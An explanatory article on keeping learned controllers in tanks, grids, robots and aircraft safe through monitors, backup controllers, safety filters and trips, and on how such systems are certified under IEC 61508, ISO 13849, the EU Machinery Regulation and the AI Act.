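# Safe Control in Smart Grids, Manufacturing and Robotics: Learned Controllers and Their Backup Systems

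## Learned controllers and the backup systems behind them

A learned controller is software that operates physical equipment using a rule learned from recorded data or in a simulator. An ordinary controller follows a rule written by an engineer. The learned rule is often a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, list building climate control, smart grids, autonomous vehicles and robotics among the fields that have tried such networks. They add that the lack of safety guarantees has limited the networks' use wherever a failure could do serious harm.

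Nobody can yet prove how most learned controllers behave in every situation, so engineers add a backup system when they connect one to equipment that can injure people or be badly damaged. The backup system consists of a monitor, which checks at each step whether the learned controller may stay in control, and a fallback for when it may not. The fallback can be a simpler controller, a component that corrects the learned controller's commands, an automatic shutdown or a human operator.

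### The control loop

Every controller is part of a control loop. The physical system being controlled, such as a tank, a power grid or a robot arm, is called the plant. Sensors measure the plant, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and an actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a power converter, carries out the command. The plant responds and the cycle repeats, perhaps once a minute in a chemical process and hundreds of times a second in a robot arm.

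Control engineers write the loop as two equations. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give them in roughly this form:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)) and u(k) = π(x(k))

Here k counts the time steps, and x is the state of the plant, meaning every quantity needed to predict its next moment, such as a level and a flow. The command is u, the outside disturbance is w, and f represents the physics. The controller is π, which machine-learning researchers call a policy. A learned controller differs from an ordinary one only in how π is obtained.

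A controller runs in closed loop when its commands reach the actuators without a person approving each one. In advisory mode, the same software only recommends an action, and a person decides whether to take it. This matters for safety because a person can reject a bad recommendation, whereas a bad closed-loop command acts on the plant within one cycle.

### How training produces a controller

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Suppose the plant is a water tank, the measurement is its level, and the command is the opening of the inlet valve. The designer writes a formula, called the reward, that scores each moment of operation. It gives points for a level near the target, deducts some for pumping energy, and deducts many more for an overflow. The network starts with random values, so at first the valve moves roughly at random. A simulator computes the level that follows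 from each command, and the reward formula scores the result. An algorithm then adjusts the network's values to make commands that led to a high total score more likely, and the process repeats over thousands or millions of runs. Engineers often then freeze the network and connect it to the plant, but in some designs it keeps learning during operation.

Reinforcement learning requires little prior knowledge. In its model-free form, as Schoellig and colleagues set out, the designer supplies a reward and defines the states and actions, but needs no equations for the plant. It needs a lot of data, which is why most training happens in simulators. In imitation learning, the network instead copies the recorded choices of an expert. The expert may be a person or model predictive control, an established method that solves an optimisation problem over a short stretch of the future at every step and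 is sometimes too slow to run on the plant's own computer.

Engineers use learned controllers despite the trouble for several reasons. Wang and colleagues cite better performance and efficiency, and not having to build a complex physical model. Engineers usually design conventional optimising controllers around a simplified model of the plant. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out that such controllers struggle once ageing parts and unforeseen interactions make the real plant behave differently from the model. A learned component can also tolerate some of that difference.

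### Why good average performance is no guarantee

Reinforcement learning maximizes the average score, which can be high even if a controller occasionally causes a disaster. Suppose an overflow carries a 100-point penalty and happens in one run out of 10,000. It lowers the average score by only 0.01 points per run, so a controller that gains 0.02 points per run by using less energy, but lets the tank fill close to the rim, scores higher than a cautious one. A larger penalty makes this risk less rewarding but does not impose a hard limit. In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

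Testing alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety when the stakes are high. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), commercial aviation requires evidence of safety against any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, or one in some 114,000 years of flight.

Six types of failure account for most of what can go wrong:

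- Conditions absent from training. A network produces an output for every input, including a storm or a load pattern that no training run contained, and its training gives no assurance that the output is sensible.
- Wrong sensor data. If a level gauge sticks at 6 m, even a faultless controller goes on filling the tank.
- Errors in the training simulator. A controller that practised with a simulated valve closing in 20 seconds will start to close too late if the real valve takes 60.
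- Unsafe trial and error. A controller that learns on the real plant has to try actions to discover their effects, and some of those actions lead into unsafe states.
- Late commands. A correct command can be the wrong one by the time it arrives, and a program stuck in an infinite loop sends nothing.
- Attack. An intruder who falsifies measurements or takes over the controller's computer can steer the plant into damage.

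Checks before deployment reduce several of these problems but cannot eliminate them, because open environments and incomplete models always leave situations that nobody anticipated. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore concludes that the purpose of the run-time layer is to limit the learned controller's authority, which does not require verifying the learned controller itself.

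### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for such a layer is older than the learned controllers it now guards. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, addressed the problem of upgrading software in factories. They describe a research department that found a better way to run a process and demonstrated the gain on a pilot plant. The change to the control code was small, but the technician who wrote the code had left, the last attempt to modify it had shut down the whole process and cost thousands of dollars, and the line manager did not want another attempt.

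The usual protection against computer failure at the time was to run the same program on several machines and take the majority's output. Sha and his co-authors saw two problems with this. The first was that identical copies contain identical design errors. The second was what they called the upgrade paradox, in which an improved program on a minority of the machines is always outvoted, while a faulty one on the majority brings the system down. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components have the first problem as much as any software does, since three copies of one network make the same mistakes.

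Their design, called Simplex, lets the redundant programs give different commands as long as each keeps the plant within the same requirements. A simple, well-understood controller can then back up a complicated new one and take over when the plant nears its limits. To demonstrate the design, they had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that stands on its end and falls without constant correction, and invited the audience to insert any bugs they liked into the control program while it ran. The bugs could not make the balancing worse than it was under the simple controller alone. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing.

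The scheme also works when the untrusted program is not an upgrade. Sha made the general point in a 2001 paper, which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as combining two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other. A neural network is well suited to being the untrusted program, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the scheme's use from safe testing and online updates to deep learning and reinforcement learning.

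A Simplex system has a learned controller, a backup controller and a monitor. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, describe an order of work that suits a single processor. In each control cycle:

1. The sensors report the state of the plant.
2. The backup controller computes its command first and writes it to the memory slot from which the actuator reads.
3. The learned controller computes its own command.
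4. The monitor predicts what would happen if the learned controller kept control for one more interval and the backup controller ran from then on.
5. If every predicted state respects the safety limits, the monitor overwrites the slot with the learned controller's command. If any does not, the backup command stands.

With this order, a safe command is still in place if the learned controller crashes or runs late. The test in the fourth step ensures that each accepted command leaves the plant in a state the backup controller can still handle, so the next cycle also starts from a safe state.

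The designer must also decide when the learned controller regains control. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, while a latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular resting position or an operator resetting it.

For Hobbs and colleagues, the main practical advantage is that the safety argument doesn't depend on the internals of the main controller. Engineers can retrain the network or make it ten times larger without repeating the proof. Safety depends instead on the monitor and the backup controller. Abdi and colleagues stress that both must run correctly in every cycle, so the original design fails if the shared operating system crashes. Sha and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem and proposed giving the safety program a higher processor priority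 than the programs it guards.

### The recoverable set

The monitor's test depends on knowing from which states the backup controller can still keep the system safe, because a system can be within its safety limits now and have no way to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

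The exact definition needs two symbols. Let C be the set of all states within the safety limits, and let φ(t; x) be the state that the plant reaches after t seconds if it starts in state x and the backup controller runs the whole time. The recoverable set is

R = { x : φ(t; x) lies in C for every t ≥ 0 }

It contains every state from which the backup controller keeps the plant within its limits forever. A computer cannot simulate forever, so Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) use a finite version in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. The backup must keep the plant in C for T seconds and bring it, at time T, into a smaller set that the plant never leaves under the same backup. The smaller set is often a safe state, a condition in which the plant can remain without causing harm, such as a stopped robot arm.

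One example is a tank that overflows at 10 m. With the inlet valve fully open and no outflow, the level rises 0.05 m/s. The monitor samples the level every 5 seconds. The backup controller only closes the inlet valve, moving it at constant speed from fully open to shut in 20 seconds.

Water keeps entering while the valve closes. The rate of rise falls in a straight line from 0.05 m/s to zero, so it averages 0.025 m/s, and over 20 seconds the level gains 0.5 m. With the valve fully open, the recoverable set therefore ends at 9.5 m. The monitor cannot wait for a reading of 9.5 m, however, because the level can rise another 0.25 m between one sample and the next. It must act by

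10 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 9.25 m

A reading just under 9.25 m is still acceptable because the next one will be just under 9.5 m, which leaves room to close the valve.

If the valve takes 60 seconds to close, the level rises 0.025 × 60 = 1.5 m during closure, so the monitor must act by 10 − 1.5 − 0.25 = 8.25 m. The slower valve reduces the usable depth by a metre, even with the same learned controller and tank. It is more dangerous if a valve slows to 60 seconds and nobody resets the monitor. The backup would then act at a reading of 9.25 m, and the tank would have to be at least 10.75 m deep.

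These thresholds assume the worst rate of rise. A monitor that also uses the actual rate, r, can allow higher levels. The 20-second valve reduces the rate by 0.0025 m/s every second, so closing it from rate r adds r²/(2 × 0.0025) = 200r² metres, and the recoverable set becomes all states with level + 200r² ≤ 10. At 0.01 m/s, closure adds only 0.02 m. If the learned controller's command leaves the valve where it is, one more sampling interval adds 0.05 m, so the tank may fill to 9.93 m before the backup has to act. The car's stopping distance likewise grows with the square of its speed.

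For plants with more variables, engineers need a systematic way to find R. One early method, reviewed by Abdi and colleagues, approximates the plant by linear equations and solves an optimisation problem that yields both a backup controller and a matrix P. The plant is recoverable wherever xᵀPx < 1, which defines an ellipsoid, and the monitor only has to evaluate that expression. This region usually leaves out many recoverable states, so the monitor intervenes too early and loses performance that engineers wanted from the learned controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) links the architecture's practical value to this problem and proposes several backup controllers whose regions complement one another. A backup that returns the plant to normal with no time limit may be of little use, so Adhikary and Dey design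 theirs to have the largest possible region and meet a recovery deadline.

### Black-Box Simplex

Proving a backup controller safe in advance is hard when the physics is strongly nonlinear, and harder if the backup is itself a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this proof and instead checks a concrete plan at every step.

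The learned controller proposes one command. The backup controller builds a sequence that starts with that command and then brings the plant to a safe state. The monitor simulates this sequence. If the sequence keeps the plant within its limits permanently, the monitor stores it and sends its first command to the actuators. If the sequence fails the check, or the check runs out of time, the monitor discards it and sends the next command from the last sequence that passed, so there is always a safe plan to follow.

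Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that the plant stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, provided the initial stored plan is safe and the monitor accepts only safe plans. A monitor that rejects every plan would meet the condition on the monitor, so the second theorem covers transparency. It shows that the main controller's commands all go through unchanged if they always leave a safe plan available, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

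The design was tested in two simulated case studies. In one, robots started evenly spaced on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. With seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the robots avoided a collision by following the stored plan. In a harder run with twelve robots, the monitor fell back on stored plans ten times. All the robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

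In the other study, simulated F-16 fighters flew toward the centre of a circle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system whose lookup table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The networks' designers had mostly analysed encounters between two aircraft, and the networks made mistakes when there were more. The monitor enforced a separation of 1,500 feet (about 460 m).

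| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the four-aircraft row, both versions were safe, but Black-Box Simplex was more transparent. It changed the aircraft's paths only as much as the separation rule required, while the networks alone sent them on wide detours.

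Neither study tested a learned main controller. The robots used model predictive control and the aircraft used a waypoint autopilot, so the case for using a neural network as the main controller rests on the theorems, not the trials. The half-foot margin with fifteen aircraft also means little unless the simulated aircraft match the real ones very closely. The method needs an accurate model, as Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge, though they add that conventional design needs one too. Speed is another concern. For seven robots with uncertain positions, the monitor's prediction took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. Simulating fifteen aircraft in turn on one processor would reduce that to less than four times, so checking a one-minute plan would take about 16 seconds in a system that chooses a manoeuvre every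 two seconds. Parallel computing would help, and a late check would affect performance before safety, because the stored plan keeps running.

Related methods differ in how far ahead they check. Kim and colleagues compare model predictive shielding, which tests a switch to the backup after exactly one update interval, with gatekeeper, which searches for the latest moment at which a switch would still work. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the main controller in charge in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in more. Both methods judge safety by the backup manoeuvre, so the main controller can lose control even when its own next action is safe, if the backup would fail from the same position.

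### Safety filters

Switching replaces the learned controller's whole command. A safety filter changes the command as little as it can. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

The learned controller outputs the command u_L, and the filter sends the command u to the actuators. Each command is a list of numbers if there are several actuators, and ‖u − u_L‖² is the squared distance between the two commands. The function h measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. Its rate of change, dh/dt, depends on u through the physics of the plant. The positive constant α, in units of one over time, sets how fast the margin may shrink.

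The condition means that dh/dt ≥ −αh. The margin h can fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, where h is large, but only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge itself, where h = 0. A plant that starts inside the set therefore stays inside. If the learned command u_L already satisfies the condition, the minimum is at u = u_L and the filter leaves the command unchanged.

In the tank example, suppose the valve is so fast that the command u sets the rate of rise directly. The margin is h = 10 − level, so dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ α × (10 − level). With α = 0.1 per second, the limit stays above the maximum command of 0.05 m/s until the level reaches 9.5 m, then tightens to 0.02 m/s at 9.8 m. With α = 1 per second, the filter would not act until 9.95 m, and would then act abruptly. With α = 0.01 per second, it would begin to reduce commands at 5 m.

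With the slow valve, h = 10 − level no longer works. The learned controller can now command only how fast the valve moves, which has no immediate effect on the level, so the command does not appear in dh/dt and the filter has nothing to adjust. The recoverable set gives a better choice, h = 10 − level − 200r². When the valve closes at full speed, the two changing terms cancel and dh/dt is exactly zero, which satisfies the condition wherever h ≥ 0. A function is called a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some permitted command satisfies the condition. It is closely related to the barrier certificate, which proves that a plant under one fixed controller never leaves a safe region.

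In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues simulated an inverted pendulum with tight limits on angle and speed. For six seconds they fed it commands meant to break those limits, alternating between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other. A scheme that switched between two controllers kept the pendulum within its limits, but it had two drawbacks that filtering is meant to fix. The safe set covered only a small part of the permitted states, and near its edge the scheme switched rapidly back and forth. This behaviour, called chattering, wears out actuators, whereas a barrier-function filter gives a smooth command.

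That smoothness has drawbacks. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle at full acceleration toward an obstacle and found the filters slightly more conservative than the switches, because the α term starts to act before the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe set. The filters also needed more computation. The main difficulty is finding a suitable h for a complicated plant. Kim and colleagues review a method that defines h as the smallest margin along a simulated backup manoeuvre, which again requires a backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping one anyway, in case disturbances push the plant to a state where the optimisation has no solution.

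### Switching, filtering, tripping and handing over

Switching and filtering both keep the plant running. After a switch, the backup controller runs it, usually with lower output or efficiency. With a filter, the learned controller continues to run the plant, and the filter removes only the part of its command that would cause harm.

A trip shuts equipment down or disconnects it when a measurement crosses a limit, as a circuit breaker does when the current is too high. On the tank, it might be a float switch that cuts power to the inlet pump. A trip needs no prediction and no knowledge of the controller. This simplicity makes it comparatively easy to certify to a safety integrity level (SIL) or performance level (PL), the standard scales for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. A trip works only where stopping is safe. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup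 has to keep it flying, for instance in a holding circle.

Handing over to a person is the most flexible response but generally the slowest. If the tank's operator needs 60 seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and start closing the valve, which takes 20 seconds to close, the level rises 3 m before the valve starts to move. The alarm would therefore have to sound at 6.25 m, whereas an automatic backup could wait until 9.25 m.

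In some systems the roles are reversed, with a person as the main controller and a machine as the backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe a training flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers during its development that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead them to do so.

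## How a backup system is certified

Certification is a formal judgement that equipment meets a safety standard, often made by an assessor from outside the company that built it. When a learned controller runs the equipment, assessors focus mostly on the backup system. The tank's backup consists of a level sensor, a valve and a short program, and an assessor can compare each of them with a written requirement. A neural network usually has no such requirement, because nobody wrote down in advance what it should do for every input. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, lists this missing specification first among the problems with verifying AI, which also include limited test coverage, unpredictability and gradual drift.

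### Why the learned controller can stay uncertified

An accident happens only if the learned controller puts the plant in danger and the backup system fails to keep it safe. If the backup almost never fails, accidents are rare however badly the learned controller performs. The Simplex architecture is based on this reasoning, which means the assessor does not have to examine the neural network.

The argument works only if the backup is independent of the learned controller, has enough authority over the plant and acts fast enough.

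Independence means that the learned controller cannot disable, delay or mislead the backup, and that one fault cannot stop both. If both rely on the same tank level gauge and it sticks, the backup cannot detect an overflow. Designers therefore give the backup its own sensor, processor and power supply where they can, although some shared causes of failure remain.

Authority means that the backup's command overrides the learned controller's and is enough to make the plant safe. Closing the inlet valve protects the tank only if all the water comes through that valve. Similarly, a backup that stops a robot arm may still let the learned controller open the gripper and drop a heavy part on someone's foot.

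The backup must be fast enough to detect the danger, decide and finish acting before harm occurs. If the backup works by closing a valve, the assessor has to see the closing time measured on the real valve, and a plan for measuring it again as the valve ages.

If one of these conditions fails, safety depends partly on the learned controller, and the assessor has to certify it after all.

### Safety integrity levels and performance levels

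Standards grade each safety function separately. A safety function is one protective action, such as closing the inlet when the level passes 9.25 m. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The standard uses one of two measures, depending on how often the function has to act. Each time it has to act is called a demand.

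| Level | Average probability of failure on demand (up to one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, has five performance levels. It measures failure only as the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, because machine guards and stops act often.

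| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Nearest SIL |
|---|---|---|
| PL a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| PL e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone, such as when a valve jams open. If a valve closes for no reason, the failure is safe and only interrupts production.

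These rates describe random hardware failures. Software fails because of programming errors, which are present from the first day and cause a failure whenever the right conditions arise, so the standards require stricter methods of specification, coding and testing at the higher levels. A SIL 2 function has to meet both the numerical target and the development requirements. Other standards cover particular equipment, including IEC 61511 for process plants, ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 25785-1 for robots that have to keep their balance.

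### What a clean record proves

A short calculation shows how long a company would have to run a system without accidents before that record could replace certification.

Assume that dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

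The section on mobile and humanoid robots comes to a figure of 65,000 operating hours. If none of those hours contained a dangerous failure, the bound is

3/65,000 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

The bound is 46 times the PL d ceiling of 10⁻⁶. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that, and it supports only PL a.

Showing that the dangerous failure rate is below the PL d ceiling would take 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one machine. A hundred robots working around the clock would need about three and a half years. During that time nobody could retrain the network or move the robots to a different kind of site, because the hours already recorded would then be for a different system. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

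Operating hours are also a poor measure of how reliable a backup is if it rarely acts. If a robot worked for 65,000 hours and nobody ever stepped into its path, the record contains no evidence that it would have stopped for someone.

A backup is easier to test because engineers can create demands on purpose. The same formula applies, with demands in place of hours. If there are no failures in m realistic trials, the upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/m, so 600 trials without a failure give a bound of 0.005. A technician can trip a relay 600 times in an afternoon. For hardware, assessors can also combine the known failure rates of mass-produced parts, which they can't do for a newly trained network because it has no such history.

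### What happens when the backup acts often

Certifying only the backup does not make the learned controller's quality irrelevant. As a first approximation,

accidents per year ≈ demands per year × probability that the backup fails on demand

A backup with a failure probability of 0.005 is in the middle of the SIL 2 range. If the learned controller needs rescue once in ten years, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 per year, or one in 2,000 years. If it needs rescue once a month, the rate is 12 × 0.005 = 0.06 per year, or one in about 17 years. The more frequent demands eliminate the safety margin even though the backup is unchanged. To bring the rate back to 0.0005 with monthly demands, the backup would need a failure probability of about 0.00004, which is in the SIL 4 range.

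The approximation no longer holds when demands are frequent compared with the tests for hidden faults. The figure of 0.005 might come from a valve that jams unnoticed about once in 100 years. Technicians test it once a year, so a jam lasts half a year on average before they find it. The valve is then out of action for half a year in every hundred, or 0.005 of the time.

When the valve is needed only once in ten years, technicians find most jams before a demand occurs, but when it is needed monthly, a demand nearly always comes first. Accidents then happen almost as often as jams, though they cannot happen more often if someone repairs the valve after each accident. For randomly timed demands, the exact accident rate is about 0.009 per year, so the simple product of 0.06 is more than six times too high. By raising demands from one in ten years to one a month, the learned controller still makes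 accidents about 19 times as frequent.

This is why the standards treat frequent demands separately. When demands come more often than the tests, the yearly test gives little protection, and safety depends on how often the valve jams. One jam in 100 years is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1 in the hourly column, although the same valve qualifies for SIL 2 in the other column.

Multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure per demand also works for frequent demands if each demand is an independent chance of failure. A monitor that misclassifies one dangerous state in 200 can meet this condition. The result is an expected number of accidents, which approximates a probability only when it is small. With one demand a day, this monitor would give about 1.8 expected accidents a year. The calculation also assumes that the backup is as reliable in a real emergency as in an average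 test. That is doubtful if the unusual conditions that cause errors in the learned controller also cause errors in the monitor.

Operators therefore have reason to record every intervention. A rising count means a rising risk, even if the backup has worked every time.

### Learning inside a safety function

So far the backup has been conventional and only the main controller has been learned. Some manufacturers also want learning in the safety function itself, for example a camera system that recognises people and stops a robot. The network is then part of the protection, so the assessor has to consider how it works.

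*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, covers both arrangements, as well as the use of AI to design safety functions. Its chapter on architecture describes ways to detect when a system should switch away from AI, which correspond to the monitor, and supervision that keeps behaviour within safe limits, which corresponds to the safety filter.

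For AI within a safety function, the report classifies technologies by whether they can comply with existing safety standards and uses by their effect on the final system, then compares the risk of each combination. For technologies that cannot comply directly, it sets out a separate three-stage procedure for deriving acceptance criteria.

Its introduction, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, raises concerns about systems that keep learning after installation. Repeated updates can strengthen a model's response to common events and weaken its response to rare, critical ones. A network's certificate applies to the version the assessor examined, and repeated updates undermine the original verification by steadily moving the network's behaviour away from what the engineers tested.

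The certification company Nemko Digital explains in *ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024* that TR 5469 is guidance and sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will set requirements on processes, methods and architectures for the same three uses, according to the project entry for Part 1 in *Artificial intelligence* by DIN, the German standards body. BSI, the British standards body, says the new series also covers how security threats affect safety. The series was still in draft in spring 2026. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, on 11 April.

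### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", including machines whose learned part has no safety role. The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning, which restricts trial-and-error learning on real equipment. The learned controller also may not block a stop command once someone has given it.

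The rules are stricter if machine learning performs a safety function. The regulation lists self-evolving safety components among six categories of higher-risk equipment, all of which a third party must assess, according to a European Parliament summary. Conventional logic units for safety functions are on a separate list that gives manufacturers a choice of assessment procedures. A manufacturer therefore has a legal as well as a technical reason to put the learned controller behind a conventional monitor.

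The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after installation, or also networks that changed during training and are now frozen. Most networks in use are frozen, so the answer determines how many products need outside assessment. The European Commission is preparing a guide, which will not be legally binding. The software vendor IBF Solutions reports on its page *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated on 11 November 2026, that the Commission has released four chapters, but that the editorial group has not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions.

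### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many AI safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act's dates, definition and treatment of machines. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported, when negotiators reached their provisional deal, that these uses include critical infrastructure, so this is the date for power grids. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

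A safety component is now one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. AI that only optimises performance or adds convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An energy-saving learned controller on a tank of hot acid has no protective purpose, but its failure could injure someone. The definition does not mention backup systems, so a manufacturer could argue that an independent trip removes the danger, and a regulator could reply that the trip is needed because the controller can fail.

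The Omnibus took machines out of the part of the AI Act where the high-risk rules apply directly. Its machinery article, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can show conformity by following harmonised standards written for the AI Act, but few of these exist. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

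For up to eighteen months, AI safety functions in new machines will fall under the Machinery Regulation's general rules and its provisions on self-evolving behaviour, but not the detailed high-risk requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, describes the aim as reorganising the duties without removing them, but says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

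Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. In their example, the driver and safety representative have no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

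The Machinery Regulation addresses only part of this complaint. If the brake counts as self-evolving, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the brake's safety decisions, and each record must be kept for a year. The records serve only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, and this rule gives the driver no right to see them.

### Certifying the whole system by proof

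Some researchers want to go further and certify the learned controller, monitor and backup together. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. Its world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and its safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

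For the tank, the world model would contain the equations for the water and the valve, with limits on the inflow. The specification might be that the probability of an overflow in a year stays below one in a million. The proof would have to cover every state, whether the learned controller or the backup is in control, and the switches between them.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, built a programme around this idea. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis published in May 2026, describes a closed-loop system of main controller, monitor and backup, with a certificate for the safety, robustness and performance of the whole system. The conventional argument covers only safety. A combined proof could also establish an upper limit on how often the backup has to take over from the learned controller, which an assessor otherwise has to estimate.

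Proofs of this kind are hard to find for systems that contain neural networks. Ammann's thesis proposes neural certificates, in which one network learns a mathematical function that serves as evidence about another network. Finding the function may take a lot of computing, but a small, trusted program can check it with much less. If training produces a bad function, it fails the check and nobody relies on it.

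One kind of certificate on the thesis's list, the supermartingale, gives a limit on probability. Its safety part works as follows. The function V assigns every state a score of zero or more, and every unsafe state a score of at least 1. The checker confirms that from any safe state, the average score one step later is no higher than the current score. It then follows that

probability of ever reaching an unsafe state ≤ V(starting state)

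A gambler who starts with £0.001, cannot go into debt and plays a game that is fair or unfavourable has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching £1. By the same reasoning, if the tank's starting state scores 0.001, the tank has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever overflowing.

### Doubts about the world model

The average score one step later comes from the world model, so the whole result depends on that model. If a proof assumes that a valve takes 20 seconds and the valve later slows to 60, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer describes the tank. Andrew Dickson argues more generally in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give certainty about symbols, not the physical world, and that for many serious threats nobody has an accurate enough model or can measure the starting conditions well enough.

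Supporters reply that a model can be cautious without being exact. The tank's model could allow for any valve closing time between 20 and 60 seconds, and the proof would hold for that whole range. This would reduce performance, because the backup would always have to act early enough for a valve that takes 60 seconds. The proof would still not cover a valve that takes 90 seconds. The programme thesis aims for models that represent this kind of uncertainty, where the range is known but the odds within it are not.

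Another reply is to check the model during operation. Ammann proposes monitors that report any mismatch between the model and incoming observations. On the tank, the monitor could time every valve movement and raise an alarm if one takes 25 seconds. This helps more with gradual changes than with a sudden failure during an emergency, and the plant still needs a fallback that works when the model is wrong.

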